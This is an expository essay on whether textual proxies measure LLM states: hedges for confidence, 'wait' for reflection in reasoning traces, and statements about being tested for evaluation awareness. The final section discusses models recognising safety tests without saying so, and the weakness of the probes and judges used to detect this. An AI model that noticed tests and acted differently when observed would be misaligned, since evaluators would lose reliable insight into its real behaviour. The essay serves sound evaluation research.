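A model could write "perhaps" when it is nearly certain and still be informative, provided it always did so. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They calculate each hedge's marker internal confidence, which is the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge in a given dataset. This measure doesn't depend on what people take the hedge to mean.

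To estimate the confidence in one sentence, they ask the model the same question 20 more times. An LLM judge compares the original sentence with each new answer and gives a score x of 0 if the two are consistent, 1 if they conflict and .5 if the new answer does not settle the matter. The confidence in sentence s is then

conf(s) = 1 − (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) / 20

If the hedge E appears in S sentences, its marker internal confidence is their average:

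MIC(E) = (conf(s₁) + conf(s₂) + … + conf(s_S)) / S

Suppose that a model writes "likely" in three sentences and that the judge compares each of them with 20 new answers.

| Sentence | Consistent | Unsettled | Conflicting | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The river likely flows north." | 18 | 0 | 2 | .90 |
| "The author was likely Danish." | 12 | 4 | 4 | .70 |
| "The film likely came out in 1961." | 8 | 2 | 10 | .45 |

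For the second sentence, the scores add up to 4 × .5 + 4 × 1 = 6, so the confidence is 1 − 6/20 = .70. The marker internal confidence of "likely" is (.90 + .70 + .45) / 3 = .68. Someone who saw only the word "likely" and guessed .68 each time would be off by .22, .02 and .23 on these three sentences, an average error of .16. Liu and Cohan calculate this kind of error on new questions from either the same dataset or a different one.

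### The same hedge on different tasks

The study covered 13 models and 11 datasets, which ranged from obscure trivia to science exams. Liu and Cohan used a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's question, to tell the models to convey their uncertainty with at most one hedge per sentence. They kept only hedges that appeared at least ten times and treated the absence of a hedge as a separate marker. The table gives their results for five models.

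| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .11 | .26 | .83 | .33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .08 | .12 | .32 | .12 |
| Qwen3-32B | .11 | .13 | .88 | .27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .16 | .29 | .46 | .18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .14 | .21 | .68 | .80 |

GPT-5's hedges indicate fairly stable levels of confidence within a dataset, but not across datasets. The average confidence behind a hedge in one dataset predicts the confidence of new sentences from the same dataset with an average error of .11, which rises to .26 on other datasets. If confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1, ignoring the hedges and always guessing .50 would give an average error of .25. A user who learned what "likely" means in GPT-5's trivia answers therefore could not apply that knowledge to its science answers.

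Even the .11 does not show that the hedges are informative. If a model's confidence is nearly always high, any hedge will predict it with a small error. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors in the study, but its hedges also vary little. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their values averages 8% of the mean, at the low end of the 8% to 29% range across the 13 models. A stricter test would check incremental validity, meaning whether the hedge improves on a guess based only on the model's average confidence in that dataset.

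Liu and Cohan's figures for Qwen3-32B allow a rough version of this test. They give the marker internal confidence of six hedges in all 11 datasets, and the pattern appears for three of these hedges in four of the datasets.

| Hedge | PopQA (trivia) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | SelfAware (some unanswerable questions) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | .66 | .67 | .92 | .96 |
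| might | .55 | .46 | .88 | .86 |
| possibly | .50 | .24 | .89 | .86 |

The dataset predicts the model's confidence far better than which of the six hedges it used. About 80% of the variance in all 66 values lies between datasets and only 11% between hedges. "Possibly" in a science answer goes with more confidence than "probably" in a trivia answer. The values for "likely" range from .57 to .96, whereas people in a survey that Liu and Cohan cite gave it a median reading of 70%. The hedges still carry some information, since "possibly" scores lower than "probably" in all 11 datasets.

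The value of a hedge such as "likely" changes with the difficulty of the questions. In seven of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's value and the model's accuracy on the dataset averages above .60. Confidence should fall when questions get harder, but a model with a stable scale would show this by choosing weaker hedges, and "likely" would keep its value.

A weaker claim is that the order of the hedges stays the same even if their values shift. Rank correlation tests this by comparing the order of the markers in pairs of datasets. For Qwen3-32B the correlation is .88, but it falls to .27 when Liu and Cohan leave out unhedged sentences. A single marker that always ranks first can cause such a difference. If four hedges rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in one dataset and 3, 1, 4, 2 in another, their rank correlation is zero. Adding unhedged sentences as a fifth marker that ranks first in both datasets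 raises it to .50.

The correlation fell in 11 of the 13 models, so most of the apparent agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. This supports recording whether a sentence contains a hedge more than it supports grading hedges on a fine scale from "possibly" to "probably". But even the simpler distinction can fail. In GPT-5's science answers, unhedged sentences have an average confidence of .74, compared with .81 for sentences containing "most likely".

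### Other reasons to hedge

People also hedge to be polite, especially with someone of higher status. To see whether models do the same, Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied the roles in the prompt. In a neutral setting, most models either expressed no uncertainty or expressed it in only one form, words or numbers. When the prompt cast the model as a citizen addressing a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. The questions were the same in both settings, so the extra hedging reflected the social situation rather than gaps in the models' knowledge.

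Ulmer and colleagues found that the mix of hedges and other certainty markers differs between newspapers, books, online comments and scientific papers. The markers most common in these texts also tended to be common in the models' answers, with rank correlations of .33 to .53. A model might therefore hedge in a science answer partly because scientists hedge in their papers. This evidence is indirect, since Ulmer and colleagues could not check whether the models were trained on these texts.

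The way a user tells a story can also change how much a model hedges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Retelling the dilemmas in a neutral third person changed 27% of the verdicts and made the models' explanations slightly more assertive, equivalent to about one fewer hedge per 1,200 words. The retelling added no facts that would justify greater confidence.

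System prompts can change hedging directly, and an instruction that improves hedging by one criterion may make it worse by another. Liu and Cohan tried a prompt that told the model it had excellent awareness of its own confidence. In earlier work, such a prompt had brought models' wording closer to what people would expect given the models' confidence. But in all four models Liu and Cohan tested with it, the differences in confidence between hedges shrank. In Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of confidence across hedges fell from 29% of the mean to 13%.

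Training a model to be cautious can also increase its hedging without changing what it knows, and may add stock disclaimers, for which a later section gives counts across 25 models. Most of the evidence that Ulmer and colleagues review, however, suggests that training discourages hedging. In one study they cite, reward models, which score answers during training, gave hedged statements negative scores. Two equally confident models may therefore hedge at different rates because their developers rewarded different styles, so a difference in hedge counts is weak evidence of a difference in confidence.

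### What a hedge list must handle

Hedges are hard to count because many of the words have other uses. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe their lexicon in unusual detail. It contains 12 hedges, including "seem", "might", "may", "maybe" and "unclear", and seven boosters, which are words that strengthen a claim, such as "clearly" and "definitely". Their score is the number of boosters minus the number of hedges per 100 words.

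Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's program matches whole words, so it does not count the "may" in "maybe" as a second hedge. Ulmer and colleagues similarly had to keep "impossible" from counting as "possible". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's program can still miscount because it ignores capitalisation, so it would count the month of May as a hedge. This matters little in moral dilemmas but could matter in answers full of dates. Its entry for "appear" accepts any ending, so it also matches "appearance".

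Negation can reverse a marker's meaning, so the program ignores any marker that has "not", "never" or a similar word among the three words before it. This rule works for "not clearly wrong" but fails for "I would not say he was clearly wrong", where "not" comes four words before "clearly". It also discards the "clearly" in "there is no question she clearly lied", even though the sentence is emphatic. Phrases of several words cause further errors. For example, the program misses the doubt in "I'm not entirely sure" because none of those words are on its list.

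Some apparent hedges are not hedges in certain kinds of text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered including "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but first read 200 random occurrences and found that none was a hedge. Most were firm judgements, such as "your reaction is reasonable". A list of hedges borrowed from another field would need the same check.

Liu and Cohan use a language model, rather than a fixed list, to extract hedges and merge variants such as "possible" and "possibly". In 300 human-annotated samples, 97% of the hedges the model extracted were correct and it missed none. This method handles unfamiliar phrases better than a fixed list does, but it is harder for others to check.

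### Whether repetition is confidence

Liu and Cohan's results depend on their criterion, so the criterion needs testing too. A model that repeats a false claim in all 20 new answers gets a confidence score of 1.00. That score may be accurate, since a person can also be sure and wrong, but consistency does not measure correctness. Tao and colleagues tested how well a related score, based on whether several sampled answers agree in meaning, predicted correctness in nine models on SimpleQA. Its AUROC ranged from .67 to .82, so agreement between answers is informative about correctness but far from conclusive.

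A more serious problem is that the judge is given the whole sentence, including the hedge. In one of Liu and Cohan's examples, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that a named person was born in Belgrade, and the sentence received a confidence of 1.00. If the new answers expressed the same doubt, they were consistent with the sentence, and the formula treated repeated doubt as full confidence. Removing the hedge before the comparison would make the criterion more independent of the proxy.

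The score also depends on how much detail the other answers include. If a model adds a true detail that none of the 20 new answers includes, the judge should mark every comparison as unsettled, which gives a confidence of .50 however sure the model is. Longer answers offer more chances for this to happen. A later section covers how length affects numerical uncertainty scores.

Agreement between answers also depends on the question format, since a model that guesses at random will give the same answer twice about half the time on a yes-or-no question but hardly ever on an open question with thousands of possible answers. Some of the variation between datasets may therefore come from the criterion rather than the hedges. Question format cannot explain all of the variation, because some of Qwen3-32B's lowest values come from HaluEval, which asks for yes-or-no answers.

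Repeating a single prompt can also make a model look more settled than it is. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 96.1% of dilemmas, the highest rate of the four models. When the researchers moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt and tested 100 dilemmas, 39% of its verdicts changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less consistent on repetition, at about 94%, but changed only 11% of its verdicts. GPT-4.1 would therefore rank as more certain than Claude if researchers only repeated the prompt, but less certain if they also varied it. Asking each question in several wordings and layouts would give a stricter criterion for testing hedges, because a model's answer would have to stay the same under changes that don't affect whether it is true.

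## "Wait" and similar words as a measure of reflection

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. These traces often contain "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively", and researchers count such words to measure reflection, meaning that the model checks, reconsiders or corrects an earlier step. A model can check a step without saying so, or write "wait" and then repeat what it has already established. The proxy is still plausible, because a person who says "wait" mid-calculation has usually noticed something. Researchers can also experiment directly by stopping a model from writing one of these words and seeing what else changes.

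### How a word list came to stand for reflection

Counting words such as "wait" to measure reflection goes back largely to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek on models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. Three experts each suggested reflective words, and DeepSeek merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during the training of one model, R1-Zero. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek interpreted this as growing reflection and reported an "aha moment" in which the model began to reconsider its own work. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that reconsideration often begins with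 "wait" or "alternatively".

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited, Not Invented* that the counts were totals rather than rates. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, so the count of almost any common word would have risen, and the list of counted words includes the common words "but" and "however".

Other researchers adopted the method with their own lists. *SRPO* (2025) counted every response containing a phrase such as "recheck", "another way", "wait", "but" or "maybe" as an "aha response", and concluded from the rising count that the model had developed the ability to verify its own work. *OPD-Aha* (2026) still reports an increase in reflection words as an increase in reflection. The lists also classify "wait" differently. *SRPO* puts it under hesitation, whereas *Steering the Teacher* (2026) puts it under backtracking and has a separate category for verification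 phrases such as "let me double-check".

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, searched a model's output on mathematics questions for 17 terms and found that "wait" made up about 97% of the reflections they detected. The model was distilled from R1, meaning it was a smaller model trained to imitate R1's output. The 97% is a share of keyword matches, so it shows that "wait" was by far the most common term on the list. It does not measure how many reflections the list missed or how many uses of "wait" introduced no reflection.

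*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that "wait" appears in over 95% of the traces of Qwen 3.5 models, but in only 17.6% of those of Mistral 4 Small and 2.7% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever reconsiders a step, or it uses different words when it does.

### What blocking a word can show

If reflection depends on the word "wait", blocking the word should remove the reflection and lower accuracy on problems that need it. But the effect on accuracy can have little to do with the measure's validity. Accuracy may stay the same because the reflection was never useful, or fall because blocking the word disrupts the model's writing.

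The test also concerns whether a model needs the word to reflect, which is different from whether the word indicates reflection. If a model still checks its work when it cannot write "wait", researchers can no longer treat the word's absence as evidence that the model did not reflect. The word could still be a good sign of reflection when the model is free to write it.

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, ran this test on two distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and AIME 2024 (30 hard competition problems). They suppressed about 30 markers in two ways. Prompt suppression told the model to use formal, objective language and avoid the listed expressions.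 Token suppression acted on the model's output, which is produced one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It set a token's probability to zero whenever that token would have completed a listed marker.

As controls, Yu and colleagues repeated both methods with randomly chosen words and with words about as frequent as the markers. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that were correct in six of the comparisons.

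| Model and method | Benchmark | No suppression | Markers | Random words | Frequency-matched words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, token | BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| 7B, token | MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 39.4 |
| 7B, token | AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| 7B, token | GSM8K | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.4 |
| 1.5B, prompt | BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 33.1 | 32.4 | 32.2 |
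| 1.5B, prompt | AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Blocking the markers did not consistently harm accuracy. The 7B model gained 2.3 points on BIG-Bench Hard and lost 1.7 on GSM8K. The largest loss in the table is on AIME, where prompt suppression cut the 1.5B model's score from 15.1% to 6.7%. The score fell just as far when the prompt listed random words instead of the markers, so the drop was probably caused by the rest of the prompt, which demanded formal language, and not by the loss of the markers. The rest of the prompt probably also explains most of this model's gain on BIG-Bench Hard, since 4.4 of the 5.1 points also appeared with random words.

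The AIME scores are imprecise because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues report averages over five runs, but all eight of their AIME scores for prompt suppression correspond to a whole number of correct answers, as a single run would produce.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the effects are specific to reflection markers, because accuracy was higher when they blocked the markers than when they blocked random control words. The choice of control words weakens this argument, because they include "first", "total", "value" and "result", which are more useful than "hmm" for solving a mathematics problem. Blocking them may simply reduce accuracy more.

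### Checking that continues without the words

Checking whether the model still reflects without the markers is a more direct test than measuring its accuracy. Yu and colleagues had an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, decide whether each response contained reflection during the reasoning, after the answer, both or neither. When token suppression blocked the markers in the 7B model, much of the reflection remained. On GSM8K, almost none of the responses that had contained reflection lost it. In one example, the model wrote that there "must be a mistake" in its understanding, reread the problem and changed its answer.

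Prompt suppression, in which the prompt told the model to avoid "wait", had a different effect. On GSM8K, it moved many of the 7B model's responses to "no reflection". On MMLU-Pro, it increased the frequency of "wait". If both effects had occurred on the same benchmark, the count of "wait" would have risen while reflection fell, but Yu and colleagues do not describe such a case.

These results show that the models can check their work without using the listed words, but not that they can do so without any verbal sign. Yu's list omits "mistake", "check", "verify" and "but", which are all on DeepSeek's list. A broader list would have caught the example above.

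The judge is another weak point. Most of the examples of reflection in its instructions contain "Wait", which would tend to make it miss reflection without the word. That bias works against Yu's conclusion, but Yu and colleagues report no check against human labels, and Kou and colleagues show why one is needed. They had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, a model whose developers released versions from every stage of training. In the experts' labels, the share of sentences that revised an earlier step rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. In one LLM judge's labels, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, even though that judge's kappa with the experts was a respectable .64. In a second judge's labels, it rose from 1.5% to 12.9%.

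### The list and the length limit

Yu and colleagues define a marker as a word that often begins reflective sentences and is more common in reflective responses than in others, a definition they took from *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025). This definition selects "wait" and "hmm", but also words that belong to a conversational style in general, including "I", "we", "let", "using", "like" and "good". A model that cannot write "I" or "we" has to rephrase much of its reasoning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing "wait" from the effect of a more impersonal style. Blocking "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in one condition and "I" and "we" in another would separate these effects.

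The experiment also cut off every response at 4,096 tokens. Zhu and colleagues tested the same two models with a limit of about 32,000 and got AIME scores of 29.2% and 55.8%, compared with Yu's 15.1% and 21.6%. With the higher limit, responses averaged 6,118 and 4,558 tokens, so many of Yu's unsuppressed responses probably ended before the model reached an answer. Under such a limit, any change that shortens the trace can raise accuracy, whether or not the removed text was useful. The limit should matter least on GSM8K, where problems are easy and need little working, and this is where blocking the markers lowered the 7B model's score.

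When the 7B model had 16 attempts at each AIME problem, suppressing the tokens raised the share it solved at least once from 48.1% to 58.8%. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reaches correct reasoning more easily without the markers, but shorter traces would have the same effect because fewer would hit the length limit. On BIG-Bench Hard, where many questions have only a few possible answers, more varied guessing could also explain part of the gain.

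An earlier experiment avoided most of this problem. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave three larger models trained with reinforcement learning a limit of 32,768 tokens and blocked 17 keywords. Accuracy on AIME 2024 changed by between −2.0 and +2.0 points, and traces became 16% to 26% shorter. In one example they examined closely, the model still checked its solution but no longer derived the same algebra five times. The blocked keywords also included ordinary words such as "but", "now" and "any".

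Three smaller distilled models did much worse under the same ban, losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that a distilled model has copied a style of reasoning built around these words and cannot easily reason another way. Yu's models were also distilled, so their accuracy might not have stayed stable under a longer limit. The evidence that the words are unnecessary is therefore stronger for the large models than for the small distilled ones.

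### More "wait" in wrong answers

*Pensez* (2025) reports that a DeepSeek model wrote "wait," 185 times in correct answers and 2,319 times in incorrect ones. If the word marked useful reflection, one might expect it to be more common in correct answers. However, these are raw counts, and task difficulty could produce such a gap even if the word were unrelated to errors on any given question.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It writes "wait" twice in every answer to an easy question and 20 times in every answer to a hard one, whether the answer is right or wrong. It gets 90 of the easy questions right but only 30 of the hard ones. The 120 correct answers contain 90 × 2 + 30 × 20 = 780 "waits", or 6.5 each. The 80 wrong answers contain 10 × 2 + 70 × 20 = 1,420, or about 18 each. Wrong answers have almost three times as many "waits" only because most are answers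 to hard questions.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for differences between questions. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with 100 responses per question from two distilled models. It counts words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm", divides the count by the length of the response, takes the difference between wrong and right answers within each question, and averages the differences. The words were still more frequent in wrong answers, so neither length nor differences between questions can fully explain why wrong answers contain more of them.

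This finding is evidence against using "wait" as a sign of good reasoning, but the word could still be a sign of reflection. A response with mistakes gives the model more to reconsider, and the model may notice a mistake without fixing it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) similarly found that R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but that reflecting did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

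Wang, Zhu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from the markers whether a response was correct. It reached F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of .75 and .86 on the two models. Like raw agreement, F1 can be high just because one class is common. If 76% of the responses were correct, labelling every response as correct would also score .86. Wang and colleagues do not state that the training and test data used different questions, so the classifier may also have learned to recognise hard questions.

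### Evidence that the words mark something real

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared reasoning traces with probes, which are simple classifiers that identify the answer a model currently favours from its internal activations. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, reconsiderations occurred twice as often near a shift of at least 20% in the probe's confidence as elsewhere. This is convergent evidence from a method that does not depend on the trace's wording. But the study found no such relation for other kinds of turning point on MMLU, or for any kind on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. In one trace, the model went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence did not change.

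A more direct test is to insert an error and check whether the model responds to it. Kou and colleagues copied correct partial solutions and added one arithmetic error to each copy. They had OLMo-3 continue both versions and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. Both versions contain the same problem, so its difficulty cannot explain a difference in how often "wait" appears.

| | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
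|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The word is clearly related to errors. Kou and colleagues summarise how well it separates the two cases with a standard measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means "wait" is equally common after errors and correct steps. During training, d′ rose from .77 to 1.29, so "wait" became a better signal of error. The word also became more common after correct steps.

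How strongly a "wait" indicates an error depends on how common errors are. If 5% of steps contain an error, then after training .05 × .737 = .037 of all steps are errors followed by "wait", and .95 × .254 = .241 are correct steps followed by it. Only .037 / (.037 + .241), or 13%, of the "waits" would then follow an error. At that error rate, "wait" is weak evidence of a mistake, but it can still be a sign of reflection, since checking a correct step is also reflection.

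The word can also cause reconsideration. Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after a correct step at points where the model had originally carried on without revising. According to an LLM judge that could not see the inserted word, the trained OLMo-3 then revised the step 20.8% of the time, compared with 21.3% after "Hold on," and 5.5% after the neutral "Next,". In *Pushback in a Haystack*, starting a response with "Wait a minute" also made some models more likely to challenge a user's false statement. Other phrases can therefore have the same effect as "wait", which helps explain why blocking the word often does little harm.

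### Where the habit of writing "wait" comes from

DeepSeek suggested that reinforcement learning had taught R1-Zero to reflect and that "wait" was the visible result. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found "wait" and "aha" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to produce R1-Zero.

Kou and colleagues traced the use of "wait" through the training of many other models. In 18 cases, developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that did not use the word. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% correct and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from other models picked up the word, and the median across all 14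 was 3.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. In OLMo-3, the word appeared during a middle stage of training whose data included such traces.

Reinforcement learning can make a model that already uses "Wait" use it more often or stop using it. It raised OLMo-3's rate from about 5 to about 13 per 1,000 tokens. In a separate experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to begin sentences with "Wait" and then applied their own version of reinforcement learning. The word disappeared, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The rate also depends on the settings used to generate text. When Kou and colleagues lowered the randomness of the trained OLMo-3's output, its rate rose from about 13 to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens.

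This work counts a word and does not measure reflection directly. Models that never write "wait" may check their steps in other ways, or may solve these problems without checking. The comparisons between models are observational, and the reinforcement learning covered only mathematics and models of up to 32 billion parameters. Still, the results show that "wait" is a poor basis for comparing reflection across models, because its frequency depends heavily on which traces a model learned from. One of the 14 fine-tuned models, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens but began sentences with "but" about 98 times per 1,000. Counting "wait" would rank it among the least reflective reasoning models, while counting DeepSeek's ten words would probably put it near the top.

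## Statements about being tested as a measure of test recognition

A language model sometimes writes that it may be in a test, for example by remarking that a scenario looks artificial or that the user is probably checking how it responds. Researchers who test models for safety count these statements because a test is informative about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. The construct is test recognition, meaning whether the model has picked up that it is being tested. The proxy is the share of responses or reasoning traces that contain such a statement, often called the rate of verbalised evaluation awareness. No fixed word list covers every phrasing, so researchers normally use an LLM judge to find the statements, and the judge's errors affect the measured rate.

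### What evaluators infer from the rate

Evaluators treat a high rate of statements about being tested as a warning that their results may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, found no serious problems in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6 but saw many such statements. It therefore decided that it could learn little about the model without substantial further experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic, the model's developer, published this explanation in the system card, the technical report released with the model in February 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the card's description of the rate as an indicator of "potential risks to the soundness of the evaluation".

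A low rate is harder to interpret. The same card contains results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tested the model before release. The institute counted unprompted mentions of being tested. It also asked the models directly whether a conversation was a test, or which of two conversations was a test.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
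| Identified a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Identified the test in a pair | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 looks the least aware of tests by the first measure and the most aware by the other two. But the direct questions are not a perfect criterion either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question about testing puts the idea into the prompt. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model had recognised the test before it was asked. The 45.5% may also be partly due to the model answering "test" more readily, which would raise the rate for real conversations too. Having the model choose between two conversations removes that bias, and on that measure the gain over Opus 4.5 is only 8 points.

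How often a model mentions being tested also depends on the tests and the counting rules. Apollo saw high levels in the same model that mentioned tests in 2.3% of the institute's interactions. Another report from the institute, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), gives rates for Sonnet 4.5 of 26.5% without reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 11.4% in the system card. Souly, Kirk and colleagues counted even hypothetical mentions, after which the models often reasoned confidently as if the scenario were real. Their rate for GPT-5 was zero, but they had no access to its reasoning traces.

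In these tests, a second model plays the user and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and start a new branch. It often does this after the tested model mentions a test. If a conversation has three branches and only the first contains a mention, the rate is 100% if a mention in any branch counts, 33% as an average over branches, and 0% if only the last branch counts. Souly and colleagues report these figures separately. They also had people review the transcripts that their LLM judge flagged, which can reveal false alarms but not statements the judge missed.

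### Comparing statements with a probe

If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, researchers need a measure that does not depend on what it writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a probe on six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. The two prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user") and the other as a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator"). At each layer of the model, they averaged the differences between the activations a for the two versions:

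v = (1/16) × sum of [a(ordinary version) − a(test version)]

The probe score for a new prompt is the dot product of its activations and v, with v scaled to length 1. By this measure, a lower score means that the prompt is more like a test.

Heidari and colleagues tested the probe on 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 100 from MASK, an honesty benchmark that pressures models to say things they have reason to believe are false. They repeated this with ten samples of prompts. In every model, the AUROC was above .7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near .5. Choosing the best of many layers makes a probe look better than fixing the layer in advance would. Several layers of the Olmo models were below chance, and in Nemotron3-49B only the earliest layers exceeded .7.

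To measure statements about being tested, the researchers collected three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, scored each response 0 for no sign of test awareness, 1 for weak or ambiguous signs, 2 for explicit awareness and 3 if the model said it was adapting its answer to the test. The last column of the table follows from the first, as explained below.

| Model | Scores above 0 | Responses scored 2 or 3 (of 3,000) | Largest possible rank correlation |
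|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 5 | .39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 3 | .39 |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | 6 | .31 |
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | 4 | .41 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | 3 | .20 |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.2% | 2 | .07 |

At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. Heidari and colleagues tested whether the prompts with the most test-like probe readings were also the ones that produced statements about being tested. The rank correlation stayed below .19 in absolute value at every layer of every model. In four of the six models, the highest value was below the highest from random directions.

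### How a floor and a narrow range shrink a correlation

Heidari and colleagues conclude that the probe and the judge track different signals. The small correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because nearly all the judge's scores are at the lowest possible value. This is called a floor effect. When a share p of responses score above 0, and nearly all of those score 1, even a probe that ranked every one of them first could reach a rank correlation of only about

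ρ(max) = √(3 × p × (1 − p))

For Qwen3-32B, p is .053 and the maximum correlation is .39. The observed correlation of .188, the highest in the study, is almost half of that maximum. It corresponds to an AUROC of about .74 for separating responses with scores above 0 from the rest, which is similar to the probe's AUROC of above .7 for separating benchmark prompts from chats. This does not validate the probe, because the best random direction reached a correlation of .134, or an AUROC of about .67, and the researchers used absolute values, so the relation could run in the wrong direction.

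A second problem is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a sample covers a small part of a variable's range. The AUROC compares benchmark prompts with chats, but the correlation uses only benchmark prompts. Suppose researchers score eight prompts, with higher probe scores now meaning more test-like.

| Source | Probe score | Statement scores of two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1 | 1 and 5 |
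| Chat | 2 | 2 and 6 |
| Benchmark | 7 | 7 and 11 |
| Benchmark | 8 | 8 and 12 |

The correlation (r) between statement scores and probe scores is .84 across all eight prompts but only .24 among the four benchmark prompts. The rank correlation falls from .88 to .45. In both cases, the average statement score rises by one point for each point on the probe, and the unexplained variation is the same. The correlation is lower among the benchmark prompts because they differ by only one point on the probe, so the unexplained variation obscures the relation.

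Heidari and colleagues scored statements only on MASK prompts, so their data cannot show how much of the relation this hides. Adding WildChat prompts would widen the range, but they differ from MASK prompts in topic, style and length, and any of these differences could raise both scores and produce a correlation without test recognition. A better design would add or remove signs of a test while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

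### Two measures without a criterion

Even an accurate correlation near zero would not show which measure was poor. In the notation of the first section, the correlation between two proxies that share no nuisance factor is the product of their loadings on the construct, a₁ × a₂. A correlation of .19 could come from an excellent probe (.95) and a poor judge (.20), the reverse, or two mediocre measures (.44 each). To distinguish these cases, researchers need a third measure or an experiment.

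The probe may respond to the format of the prompt. Heidari and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the two versions in each of their 16 pairs match in style, length and topic. Matching makes format less likely to have influenced how the direction was built, but the direction can still respond to format in new prompts. The random-direction control does not rule this out either, because it shows only that the probe's direction separates the two sources better than an arbitrary one. In Nemotron3-49B, averaging the probe score over all the words of the prompt reversed the result in the middle and late layers, where MASK prompts looked more like ordinary use than the chats did (AUROC of about .3).

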